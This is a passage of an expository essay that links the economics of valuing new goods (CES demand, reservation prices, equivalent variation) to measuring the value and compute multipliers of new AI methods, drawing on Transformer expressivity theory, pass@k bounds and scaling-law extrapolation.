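U = [Σᵢ aᵢ · qᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where aᵢ is again a measure of taste. With two goods, σ equal to 0.5 and both taste measures set to 1, this becomes

U = 1/(1/q₁ + 1/q₂).

In this case U is always smaller than either quantity. A household with a million loaves of bread and a tenth of a month of phone service has a U below 0.1, and with no phone service its U is zero. Whenever σ is 1 or less, each good is essential, meaning that no amount of the others makes up for its absence. The gain from a new good is then infinite, as Feenstra notes.

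Such a model cannot describe a really new good. It implies that buyers had no satisfaction at all before the good appeared, yet households lived tolerably well before mobile phones. Feenstra and Shiells (1996), in *Bias in U.S. Import Prices and Demand*, therefore require σ > 1, since otherwise the set of goods on sale could never change.

If an economist measures an own-price elasticity below 1 for a new good at its current price, the good's value is infinite only if the elasticity stays that low at every higher price. A household might hardly react when its phone bill rises from 10 to 11 dollars a month, yet go back to writing letters at 500 dollars. The straight-line estimate in the previous section gave a finite surplus of 120 dollars at an elasticity of 0.5 because demand along a straight line becomes more elastic as the price rises.

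### New suppliers of US imports

Feenstra developed the formula to study a puzzle about American trade. Economists had often estimated that US imports rise by much more than 1 per cent when US income rises by 1 per cent. Foreign demand for American goods appeared to respond less to foreign income, so if all countries grew at the same rate, the US trade balance would keep getting worse. One suggested explanation was that import price indices left out new suppliers. If shoes from newly exporting countries make imports cheaper or more varied, and the index does not record this, the extra imports will look like an effect of rising income.

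Feenstra applied the formula to six manufactured imports and treated each supplying country's version of a product as a separate good. He needed a value of σ for each product. He believed existing estimates were too low, and so exaggerated the gains, because of the problem Hausman had tried to avoid by using prices in other cities.

Finding suitable instruments for every product and country was nearly impossible. Feenstra instead assumed that shifts in demand are unrelated to shifts in supply, and estimated σ from differences between countries in how much their prices and sales vary. The assumption can fail if, for instance, a supplier improves its shoes, since both its costs and the demand for its shoes may rise.

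The estimates were at least plausible. For products such as men's leather athletic shoes, cotton knit shirts and steel, σ was between 3 and 8. As a check, he also estimated σ for gold and silver bullion. It should be very large for these, because one country's gold is as good as another's, and he obtained 25 and 40. A new supplier with 10 per cent of the market would lower the index by about 5 per cent if σ is 3, but by only 0.4 per cent if σ is 25.

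*New Goods and Index Numbers*, an earlier version of the study, found that including the new suppliers significantly lowered the price index for imports from developing countries. The published article reports that the corrected indices explain part, but not all, of the high response to income.

Feenstra and Clinton Shiells then extended the correction to all US imports. They estimated that the aggregate import price index rose 1 to 2 percentage points a year too fast. With the correction, the estimated response of imports to a 1 per cent rise in income fell from 2.5 to 1.7 per cent. Other economists had earlier used foreign countries' capital stocks as a sign of their new products, but this lowered the estimate only to 2.2 per cent.

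The correction of 1 to 2 points is an approximation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collects prices from a sample of importing firms, and the formula requires spending on the sampled products. Feenstra and Shiells did not have those figures, so they used spending on all products from the sampled countries. A falling share for those countries may reflect the arrival of new suppliers, or price cuts by existing suppliers outside the sample. The method is also unsuitable for goods that multinationals ship between their own factories and subsidiaries, which are a large part of trade in some industries.

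In 2006, Christian Broda and David Weinstein applied the formula on a much larger scale, to about 30,000 categories of US imports. Feenstra's lecture gives their median estimates of σ as 3.6 for 1972 to 1988 and 2.9 for 1990 to 2001. They valued the growth in import variety between 1972 and 2001 at 2.6 per cent of US gross domestic product in 2001.

Broda and Weinstein did not count American products that disappeared as imports arrived. Feenstra shows that, in a standard theoretical model where firms differ in efficiency, trade drives the least efficient domestic firms out of business, and consumers lose exactly as much from reduced domestic variety as they gain from new imports. The country still gains in that model, but through more efficient production. The 2.6 per cent figure therefore measures only the gain from new imports, and the net gain to consumers from variety may be much smaller.

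### Frozen orange juice

Diewert and Feenstra later compared CES demand with a model in which reservation prices are finite. They used checkout data on 19 kinds of frozen orange juice from one store in Dominick's, a supermarket chain in the Chicago area, and grouped the weekly sales into 39 four-week periods. Two of the juices were first sold in the ninth period. Another left the shelves twice and returned both times.

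To estimate σ, they calculated the change in the logarithm of each juice's share of sales from one period to the next, and subtracted the same change for a reference juice. They did the same with quantities. Under CES demand, these steps remove the taste for each juice and everything that affects all juices equally, which leaves

relative change in log share = ((σ − 1)/σ) · (relative change in log quantity) + error.

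The estimated slope was 0.849, so σ was 6.62. On average, the equation accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the data, which Diewert and Feenstra consider remarkable for an equation with only one unknown to estimate. But some of that fit is automatic, because a juice's share of sales is its price times its quantity, divided by total sales, so quantity appears on both sides of the equation.

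With this σ, the two new juices raised buyers' satisfaction by 0.83 per cent relative to what they got from frozen juice before. The juice that left and returned twice had almost no net effect. Its departures raised the index by 0.40 and 0.44 per cent, and its returns lowered it by 0.49 and 0.35 per cent. These changes cancelled because the juice had nearly the same share of sales when it returned as when it left. They need not cancel for other products.

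The alternative was a quadratic utility function,

U = [Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · qᵢ · qⱼ]^(1/2),

with a separate coefficient aᵢⱼ for each pair of juices. Some juices can therefore be closer substitutes than others. An economist who has estimated the coefficients can put a quantity of zero into the price equation for a missing juice and read off its reservation price, which is finite.

The added flexibility makes the model hard to estimate. With 19 juices it has 190 coefficients, too many for the data, so Diewert and Feenstra reduced these to 111 and fitted them to 680 observed prices. The fit was uneven across juices, and for the one that was not always sold, the equation explained only 28 per cent of the variation in its observed prices. The estimate of its reservation price when it was absent is therefore doubtful.

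The estimated gain from the two new juices was 0.13 per cent under the quadratic model (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.40) and 0.83 per cent under the CES model (0.75 to 0.91). The CES gain was about six times the quadratic one, although Diewert and Feenstra had expected it to be not much more than twice as large.

They trace the difference to two features of the demand curves. At the prices buyers paid, demand was about three times as elastic in the quadratic model as in the CES model, which makes the CES gain about three times as large. The CES curves also bend more, with a long tail at high prices, and this roughly doubles the gain. Multiplying the two effects gives the factor of six.

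Diewert and Feenstra conclude that CES demand may overstate the benefits of new products. They give two reasons: a finite price is enough to put a customer off, and a single σ cannot describe markets in which some products are closer substitutes than others. By their breakdown, the single σ matters more here. The factor of three comes from how readily buyers switch at ordinary prices, and the factor of two comes from the long tail, which is where the infinite reservation price belongs.

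They still consider the CES method practical for statistical agencies, and the quadratic model much too demanding for most datasets. The CES method would give an agency a procedure that others could reproduce, as the National Research Council panel wanted, but for these juices it would have estimated the gain at six times the figure from the more flexible model. Juice sales from one store are too little evidence to say whether an error of that size is typical.

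As a possible compromise, Diewert and Feenstra suggest testing the translog expenditure function, a common model with finite reservation prices, on checkout data. They expect its adjustment for new goods to be about half as large as the CES one. In 2017, Feenstra and Weinstein got that result when they applied a simple version to US imports. In the translog model, new products can also force existing sellers to lower their profit margins, which CES demand rules out. When Feenstra and Weinstein included this effect, the total gain was about as large as Broda and Weinstein's CES estimate.

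Whether a new good has a finite value therefore depends on how well other goods can replace it. Under CES demand the reservation price is infinite both for the juices, where σ is 6.62 and the gain is under 1 per cent, and for a good that buyers can't do without, where σ is 1 and the gain is infinite. A finite reservation price guarantees a finite surplus, but only because it implies that buyers would switch to something else at some price. Likewise, an ability that only a new AI method provides has a finite value if the people who use it could get by with something else, even if no amount of compute would let the old method provide that ability.

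## Testing whether the older method could reach the ability with more compute

To value an AI method that seems to enable a new ability, an analyst first has to find out whether the older method could reach that ability with more compute. If it could, a compute multiplier exists, even if it is very large. Failed runs of the older method don't settle this, because three different situations can produce the same test scores. The ability may be provably out of reach of every model the older method can produce. It may be reachable, but only with an astronomical amount of compute. Or researchers may not have used enough compute yet.

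Only a proof can show that a ratio is infinite, because an experiment covers a finite range of budgets. If the older method fails throughout that range, the experiment shows only that the ratio is larger than some number.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Computer scientists have proofs of this kind for the Transformer, which passes a text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates all tokens at once, first combining information from other tokens and then applying a small calculation to each. This design makes training fast, but it limits how many calculations can build on one another. A model with 32 layers can complete only 32 rounds before it has to output its next token.

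Some tasks seem to need more rounds as the input gets longer. Suppose five cups stand in a row and a text lists 1,000 swaps of two cups. Updating the order after every swap takes 1,000 rounds. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the resulting rearrangements in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds, because 2^10 is 1,024. Nobody knows how to do it in a fixed number of rounds for lists of any length without an enormous increase in hardware.

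Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the proofs start by building a small circuit of logic gates that computes the same function as one layer. A transformer with a fixed number of layers then corresponds to a circuit whose depth stays the same however long the input is. If the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length, a common assumption, every problem the transformer can solve belongs to a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length.

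In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) list problems that lie outside TC⁰ if standard conjectures are right. These problems include tracking a changing state (as in the cups example), deciding whether a route connects two points in a network, and solving systems of linear equations. The limits apply even to a model with ideal weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so no amount of data or training compute would overcome them. The compute ratio on these tasks is therefore infinite for long enough inputs.

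But the conjectures remain unproven. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that no one has ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Theorists doubt that it does, but if it did, these tasks would be within reach.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, found a limit that needs no conjecture. They studied chains of look-ups in which each look-up needs the result of the one before. A Transformer of the kind used in language models, with L layers, cannot compute a chain of L look-ups whenever

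H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

Here n is the number of tokens in the prompt, H is the number of attention heads (the units that gather information), d is the size of each head and p is the number of bits in each stored number. A model with one more layer needs very few parameters for the same task. But the theorem only sets a minimum width for the model with L layers, so it doesn't rule out that a wide enough model with L layers could do the task.

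At realistic sizes, the theorem does not imply even a need for more compute. If H times d is 4,096 in a one-layer model that stores 16-bit numbers, the left side is 65,536. The theorem then applies only to prompts of at least 65,536^16 tokens, or about 10^77, and with more layers the prompt would have to be even longer. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) examines whether the limit matters on ordinary benchmarks, whose prompts are a few hundred or a few thousand tokens long. In the one confirmed case where written reasoning lowered accuracy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 28.7 percentage points on a coding test. The paper had placed that test outside TC⁰, where the theory would suggest that reasoning helps.

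### What "more compute" is allowed to change

The proofs based on TC⁰ apply to models that have a fixed number of layers and answer immediately. A developer with a larger budget could add layers or let the model write out intermediate steps before answering (a chain of thought). *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) compares such changes. The table combines its results with those of Merrill and Sabharwal's 2023 paper, using n for the length of the input.

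| What may grow with n | What the Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Width, as a polynomial in n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Reasoning steps, in proportion to log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Layers, in proportion to log n | All state tracking with a fixed number of states; connections in a network |
| Reasoning steps, in proportion to n | All state tracking with a fixed number of states |
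| Reasoning steps, as a polynomial in n | Every problem solvable in polynomial time, and no others |

Reasoning steps help because each token the model writes becomes part of its input. The model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, so it needs to work out only one swap at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that T steps are enough to compute anything a circuit with T gates can.

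Extra layers help because they allow more rounds of merging. According to the formula in the 2025 paper, a model with 32 layers can track state across at least 54 symbols, and one with 80 layers can do so across about 220,000. (The paper's introduction gives figures about twice as high.) Weights that work at these lengths exist, but training may not find them.

Merrill and Sabharwal therefore also trained models on a version of the cups task, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements. They recorded the longest sequence on which each model was at least 95 per cent accurate. Among models of the same width with 6 to 24 layers, the number of layers needed for n rearrangements grew as 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8. Among 6-layer models with widths w from 128 to 1,024, the longest such sequence had 7.2 · log₂ w − 41.7 rearrangements.

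For a sequence of 1,000 rearrangements, the first fit gives 32 layers and the second gives a width of more than 10^43. A single square table of weights at that width would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The width figure is extrapolated from a line fitted to only four widths, so the exponent could be far off. Still, a wide enough model with 6 layers must exist for any fixed length, because it could store the answer to every possible sequence, so the compute ratio is finite in theory but useless in practice.

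Smaller design choices also affect what a model can compute. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) considers models that repeat some of their layers and receive blank filler tokens as extra space for calculation. With enough of both, these models approach the full class of problems that computers can solve efficiently in parallel, though they remain less powerful than models with a long chain of thought. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that the benefit of repeating layers depends on whether numerical precision can grow with the input.

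An analyst who calls an ability unreachable "at any compute" has to say how the extra compute could be used. If it can only train the same network for longer, sufficiently long versions of many sequential tasks remain unreachable, but they become reachable if it can also add layers or reasoning steps.

A proof about one task is also weak evidence of average performance. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Transformer with recurrent layers, which carry a running memory from one token to the next. They prove that such hybrids can solve some formal problems related to running computer code that neither kind of layer can solve alone, so the compute ratio on those problems is infinite. On ordinary measures, the hybrid had only a modest advantage. It reached the same loss with 35 per cent less training compute,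 a gain of about 1.5 times, and the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49 per cent less, a gain of about 2 times.

### Repeated attempts with a checker

An older method can also use extra compute to make more attempts at the same problem. A language model picks each token at random from a probability distribution, and the usual formula for that distribution gives every token a probability above zero. Any finite answer therefore has some chance of appearing. If someone can recognise a correct answer, the model can keep sampling until it produces one.

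Pure guessing would take an impractical number of attempts. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so choosing tokens uniformly at random produces a given 100-token answer about once in 10^470 attempts. Developers often restrict a model's choice to the most probable tokens, which gives some answers a probability of exactly zero. The same trained model can therefore have a finite ratio under one sampling rule and an infinite ratio under another.

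If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. The chance of at least one success in k attempts, which researchers call pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

When every attempt fails, this formula gives an upper limit for p. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts, an analyst can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below about 0.0029, because a higher p would produce that many failures in a row less than 5 per cent of the time. If the newer method succeeds on its first attempt, and an attempt uses the same amount of compute with either method, the older one needs at least about 340 times as much compute.

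| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit for p (95%) | Lower limit for the compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 34 |
| 1,024 | 0.0029 | 342 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 334,000 |

The lower limit rises in proportion to the number of failures but stays finite. It is a ratio of the compute needed to run a model, which is used again for every question, while training compute is used only once. Running a model with 340 times as much compute may be acceptable for one important proof but impractical for a service that answers a billion questions.

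The number of attempts needed depends heavily on whether the checker can test each step or only the finished task. Suppose a task has 500 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.9. It will get all 500 right about once in 7.6 × 10^22 attempts. If the checker can test every step and let the model retry it, the whole task takes about 556 single-step tries. Without any checker, the user has no way to choose among the model's answers, so a high pass@k gives that user no new ability.

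### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers have used pass@k to argue about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. In this type of training, which is behind today's reasoning models, the model attempts problems that a program can mark, and training makes the successful attempts more probable.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the original models caught up and then solved more of the problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already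 produce. If so, reinforcement learning has a finite multiplier on these problems, roughly the number of attempts the original model needs to catch up.

Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *ProRL* after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed in every attempt, and they argue that long enough training extends what a model can do. But failure in every attempt gives only a lower limit for the ratio, as in the table above. The starting model had also learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, so the experiment doesn't compare reinforcement learning with ordinary pretraining alone.

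The two findings can both be true, because the models, tasks and length of training differ. Yue and colleagues' evidence may also overstate the original models' ability. On a test whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 64 per cent chance of getting a question right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Reading the reasoning behind the correct answers helps to separate skill from luck, but this is slow for thousands of attempts.

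Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that reinforcement learning needs a certain rate of success before it has anything to reinforce. This fits the view that the training starts from things a model can already do occasionally. But the model could still combine skills from easier problems to solve one that it would otherwise solve once in a billion attempts. A user could never have paid for a billion attempts, so it matters little to them whether the ability is new or only more reliable.

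According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho and Berg (2025) estimate in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that the shift from conventional to reasoning models was worth about ten times the pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. This single figure for overall performance is compatible with a ratio in the hundreds or more on particular problems, and it doesn't show how the gain changes with scale. Forethought finds no study that gives the gain from reinforcement learning as a clean function of compute, and cites evidence that small models level off far below larger ones that have trained for longer.

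### Extrapolating from small LSTMs and Transformers

For most pairs of methods, researchers have only results over a range of compute budgets, without a proof or a checker. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs with Transformers shows how far such results can be extrapolated.

They trained a modern Transformer, an early-style Transformer and an LSTM with a single layer, all on the same collection of web text. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. For each design they tested eight learning rates (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights) at 11 model sizes, and used the results to set the rate for every run. They then took the runs with the lowest loss for their compute, from 10^16 FLOP upwards, and fitted the curve

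loss = 1.9 + A · C^(−α).

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the early one and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the Transformer's exponent is larger, its advantage over the LSTM widens with the budget. The fitted curves explain at least 98 per cent of the variation, and the statistical error in each exponent was at most 0.001.

Gundlach and colleagues obtained their total gain of 3,360 times by extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The step from the LSTM to an early Transformer contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7, and the other innovations contribute a factor of 2.6.

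The largest Transformer in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. When extrapolating that far, a small error in the exponents becomes a large error in the gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by varying the 0.026 gap between the exponents by 25% in each direction.

| What stays fixed when the gap changes | Lowest total gain | Highest total gain |
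|---|---|---|
| The measured loss at 10^16 FLOP | 485 | 35,860 |
| The coefficient A | 17 | 2.16 million |

Changing the exponent while keeping A fixed pivots the curve around its value at 1 FLOP, far less compute than any real experiment uses. Changing only the LSTM's exponent by a quarter of the gap changes the part of its predicted loss above 1.9 by more than a fifth at 10^16 FLOP, where the true value is known. The range from 17 to 2.16 million therefore includes curves that contradict the data. The range from 485 to 35,860 is more informative, but its ends still differ by a factor of 74.

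A quarter of the gap is a large change to test, more than six times the statistical error in either exponent, but Gundlach and colleagues expect most of the uncertainty to come from other sources, including the tuning of the models. Researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers well but hardly studied how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might improve faster with compute. That would make the gain smaller.

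Historical results offer a rough check of the extrapolation over a shorter range. At 2017 compute levels, the extrapolation puts the Transformer's advantage at about 77 times. Sanderson and colleagues give a figure of 20 times from their translation example and an upper figure of 50. The upper figure comes from a large Transformer that took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train and performed about as well as a group of older networks that took 1.2 × 10^21. Those networks were not LSTMs and the task was different, so the figures needn't match, but they are similar in size.

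The other parts of the total are also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues allow a constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought cites two later studies, one that puts the gain at 7 times at 10^22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20 times at 10^20. In both, the gain grows with compute. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, warns that some methods help only large models and do little for small ones, or even harm them. Small experiments can therefore lead researchers to reject a method that would have enabled an ability at a larger scale.

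Extending a loss curve is much like extending a demand curve to the price at which nobody buys. In both cases, the chosen equation determines the results beyond the data, as it did for Hausman's cereal. Gundlach and colleagues' curve has the same form as constant-elasticity demand, with compute in place of price and the loss above 1.9 in place of the quantity sold. Because all the designs share the floor of 1.9, the multiplier can't be infinite.

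The data give only weak support for a shared floor. When Gundlach and colleagues let each design have its own floor, the best fits were all close to 1.9. But the fitted losses in the experiments fall only to about 4.0 for the Transformer and 4.8 for the LSTM, and curves with slightly different floors look much alike at losses that high. If the LSTM's true floor were 2.2 and the Transformer's 1.9, no amount of compute would get the LSTM to a loss between the two. Gundlach and colleagues also recalculated the total gain with floors from 1.6 to 2.2 and found that it changed little, but each time they used the same floor for all the designs. Their experiments show that the LSTM needs much more compute, but not whether it would level off at a higher loss.

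### A new harness for GPT-6 Astra

A change of method doesn't have to involve training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes information between a model and the puzzles. It scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model.

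Nobody retrained the model between the two scores, so the ratio of training compute used is 1. The compute multiplier, by contrast, is how many times as much training compute a model would need to score 99.9 per cent with the standard harness, and it is unknown. To estimate it, researchers would have to use the standard harness to test a series of similar models trained with increasing amounts of compute. A single score of 62.7 per cent is compatible with a small multiplier, a very large one, or a plateau below 99.9 per cent.

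## Choosing the good, the buyer and the direction of comparison

A reservation price can give an ability a finite value even when the old method cannot reach that ability with any amount of compute. To find this price, an analyst has to define the new good and the buyer. The analyst also has to choose whether to ask how much a buyer who has the good would give up to keep it, or how much a buyer without it would need in compensation. The two amounts are nearly equal for a small improvement. For a large one, a buyer might give up half their income to keep the good, even though no amount of income could make up for not having it.

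### The ability as a good, or the method as an input

Suppose a software company has 100 units of compute a month and has long used AI models to translate documents, at 1 unit per document. A new training method now produces models that can also repair faults in the company's code, which no earlier model could do, at 5 units per repair. If the ability to repair code is the new good, its price is the compute that one repair takes. The company's income is its 100 units, and its demand is the number of repairs it would buy at each price. Last year's price was infinite, so the analyst uses the company's reservation price instead. If the company would rather pay a programmer once a repair took 20 units, its reservation price is 20.

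The buyer could instead be the laboratory that trains the models. The new good is then the training method, an input the laboratory uses alongside compute, data and staff. The price of the method is whatever the laboratory gives up to use it, such as a licence fee, engineers' time or some of its compute. The laboratory's whole budget serves as its income in the model. It wants the method only for the models it can make, so its demand depends on what those models will earn or achieve. Once its engineers know the method, they can use it in every training run, so the laboratory chooses only whether to adopt it, not how much to buy. The reservation price is therefore the most the laboratory would give up to have the method at all.

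The software company and the laboratory can put very different values on the same advance. If only one laboratory knew the method, that laboratory could charge the company almost as much as the repairs are worth, so it would give up a lot to have the method. If every laboratory knew it, competition would push prices down, so the company would keep most of the gain and the method would add little to any one laboratory's profit.

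*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper on how fast AI might improve itself, values new capabilities from a developer's point of view. It counts AI software as having doubled when a developer can run twice as many copies of a model on the same hardware, and it counts a new capability as one doubling if it speeds up AI research as much as doubling the copies would. The paper calls this conversion speculative, and the conversion has a large effect on the result. The paper assumes that the compute needed to train a model of given ability halves every six months, but that software measured in copies doubles every three months, on the judgement that access to better capabilities is worth more than twice as many copies. The conversion has no finite result if, as Tadepalli argues about students and Alec Radford, no number of weaker researchers can do the work of a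 stronger one.

A compute multiplier involves no buyer. A researcher calculates it from two curves of performance against compute and a level at which to compare them, so it would be the same however many people wanted the ability. Suppose one new method lets models design antibiotics, another lets them write crossword clues in Sumerian, and the older methods allowed neither. Both multipliers are infinite, but the reservation prices would differ enormously because they depend on what people would give up for each ability.

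### Three measures of one new good

A small invented example shows how the direction of comparison affects the result. A buyer gets satisfaction

U = x/(1 + x) + n/(1 + n)

from x units of an old good and n units of a new one. Each extra unit adds less than the one before, and neither good can contribute more than 1, however much of it the buyer has. The buyer has 2 dollars, and both goods cost 1 dollar a unit.

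Before the new good exists, the buyer spends everything on the old one and gets 2/3. Once both are on sale, the buyer buys one unit of each and gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

The reservation price is the price at which the first small amount of the new good gives a buyer as much satisfaction per dollar as a little more of the old good. A buyer with 2 units of the old good gains satisfaction at a rate of 1/(1 + 2)², or 1/9, per additional dollar spent on it. The first small amount of the new good adds satisfaction at a rate of 1 per unit. It is the better purchase at any price below 9 dollars, so the reservation price is 9 dollars.

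At a price of p dollars, the buyer's demand for the new good is (3 − √p)/(p + √p), which is 1 unit at 1 dollar and zero at 9 dollars. The consumer surplus is the area under this curve between those prices, which is 8 · log 2 − 4, or about 1.55 dollars.

The compensating variation is the income that could be taken from a buyer who has the new good so that they are only as well off as before it existed. With both goods on sale and only 1 dollar to spend, the buyer takes half a unit of each and gets 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, the same as with 2 dollars and no new good. The compensating variation is therefore 1 dollar.

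The equivalent variation is the extra income that a buyer without the new good would need to be as well off as with it. Here the buyer would have to reach a satisfaction of 1 from the old good alone. The buyer reaches 0.909 with 10 dollars, 0.990 with 100 dollars and 0.999999 with a million dollars. No income is enough, so the equivalent variation is infinite even though the reservation price is only 9 dollars.

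These results are consistent because 9 dollars is the reservation price at an income of 2 dollars. A richer buyer has plenty of the old good and would pay more for the new one. At an income of 100 dollars, the reservation price is 101², or 10,201 dollars. Hausman's formula for y* needs the reservation price of a buyer who has already received the compensation, and in this example that price has no limit. Using 9 dollars instead would give a y* of 6 dollars, and the equivalent variation would seem to be 4 dollars. But a buyer with 6 dollars would still buy a third of a unit of the new good at 9 dollars, so the calculation would not describe a buyer who has none of it.

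For phone service that takes a small part of a household's budget, the two reservation prices are nearly the same. To show how the difference grows, the next table multiplies the new good's term in the formula by a weight between 0.25 and 1. All amounts are in dollars.

| Weight on the new good | Reservation price | Compensating variation | Consumer surplus | Equivalent variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
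| 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.38 |
| 0.9 | 8.10 | 0.92 | 1.38 | 17.27 |
| 1 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 1.55 | infinite |

At a weight of 0.25, the three measures are within a few cents of one another, so consumer surplus is a reasonable substitute for either of the other two. At 0.9, the equivalent variation is about 19 times the compensating variation. The compensating variation is limited by the buyer's income, since a buyer with 2 dollars can't give up more than 2 dollars, but the equivalent variation has no such limit.

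The result also depends on the buyer's income. With a weight of 1 and an income of 1 dollar, the buyer gets a utility of 2/3 when both goods are on sale. The buyer would need 2 dollars to get the same utility from the old good alone, so the equivalent variation is 1 dollar. The equivalent variation rises to 4.50 dollars at an income of 1.50 dollars and is infinite at an income of 2 dollars.

### Past incomes that could not buy modern goods

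Economic historians face the same choice when they compare living standards over a long period. In *How Fast Is Modern Economic Growth?*, DeLong (1998) starts from official figures for an American worker's annual output, about $7,500 in 1867 and $60,000 in 1998, both in 1998 dollars. A worker with $7,500 in 1998 could buy antibiotics, a television and the electricity to run it, none of which anyone could buy in 1867. Nathan Rothschild, the wealthiest person of his time, died in 1836 of an abscess that antibiotics costing less than $10 would now cure.

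DeLong asks how many times the average income someone in the past would have needed to live as well as an average American today. This is another form of the equivalent variation, and he answers that growth has been "off the scale". He made a similar point in *Cornucopia* (2000), writing that most Americans now enjoy comforts that the richest people of earlier centuries could not have had.

He then reverses the question and asks what income today would give the standard of living of an average worker just after the Civil War. The Boskin Commission, which reviewed the US Consumer Price Index, had estimated that official figures understate productivity growth by about 1 percentage point a year. DeLong extends that correction back to the 1860s and gets $4,000 a year. (By his account the correction implies that productivity grew thirty-two times, which would turn $60,000 into about $1,900. He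 does not explain the difference.)

DeLong finds even $4,000 unreasonable, because someone that poor can hardly afford modern communications, entertainment or transport and so gains little from their existence. He doubts that the Boskin correction, which is an average, applies at the bottom of the income distribution. If the poor gained nothing from new goods, the answer would be close to the official $7,500. Both sums are finite, whereas no income in 1836 would have saved Rothschild.

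In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell generalizes the argument by imagining a society whose only consumer good is the horse. More horses make people better off, but only up to a limit, and a middle-class person in a rich country today plausibly lives better than anyone could with horses alone. Trammell thinks it is a mistake to respond to such comparisons, as economists often do, by saying that official statistics overstate inflation, because a better price index would still have to express modern life as some number of horses. William Nordhaus had proposed valuing really new goods by the income at which people would be just as happy without them, but Trammell replies that in some cases no such income exists.

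Trammell gives everyone in the imagined society more horses in the same proportion, so that nobody gains in rank. This answers the possible objection that a person with a million horses would enjoy having the status of Genghis Khan. The comparison is then between an ordinary person with a great many horses and an ordinary person today.

In his formal model, people spread their spending evenly over all the kinds of goods on sale. If there are G kinds, each costs 1 dollar a unit, and a person spends M dollars in total, satisfaction is

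U = G · [1 − (G/M)^(γ−1)]/(γ − 1),

where γ is above 1 and measures how quickly people tire of more of the same good. The formula holds when M is large enough for people to want some of every kind, which means at least γ^(1/(γ−1)) · G, or 2G when γ is 2. As M grows, U approaches G/(γ − 1), and only new kinds of goods can raise that limit.

Suppose γ is 2. A person who spends 100 dollars on 10 kinds of goods gets a utility of 9, and no amount of spending on those goods could raise it above 10. With 12 kinds on sale, the same 100 dollars gives a utility of 10.56. The equivalent variation of the two new kinds is therefore infinite. The compensating variation is 52 dollars, because a person who can buy all 12 kinds needs only 48 dollars to reach a utility of 9.

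The elasticity of substitution σ in this model is 1/γ, which is below 1. In the CES model, a σ below 1 means that people had no satisfaction before the latest good appeared. Trammell avoids this by letting a good that people don't consume add zero to the total instead of a large negative number. The horse owners he imagines have worthwhile lives, but there is a limit to how satisfied they can be.

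Whether real goods have such a ceiling is hard to test. Trammell accepts that many new products, such as a loaf of bread twice the usual size, only give people more of what they had. He suggests that a widening range of products could help to explain why people seem to dislike risk more than they dislike being much richer later than now. Money saved for the future will buy things that nobody sells yet, so it stays valuable even to people who expect to be rich. This is weak support, since he also names habit and rivalry with neighbours as possible explanations. In *When GDP Misleads*, a set of slides labelled preliminary and incomplete, Trammell and Jones (2026) add that another dollar may be worth almost nothing to Bill Gates or Jeff Bezos.

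### Two ratios for one method

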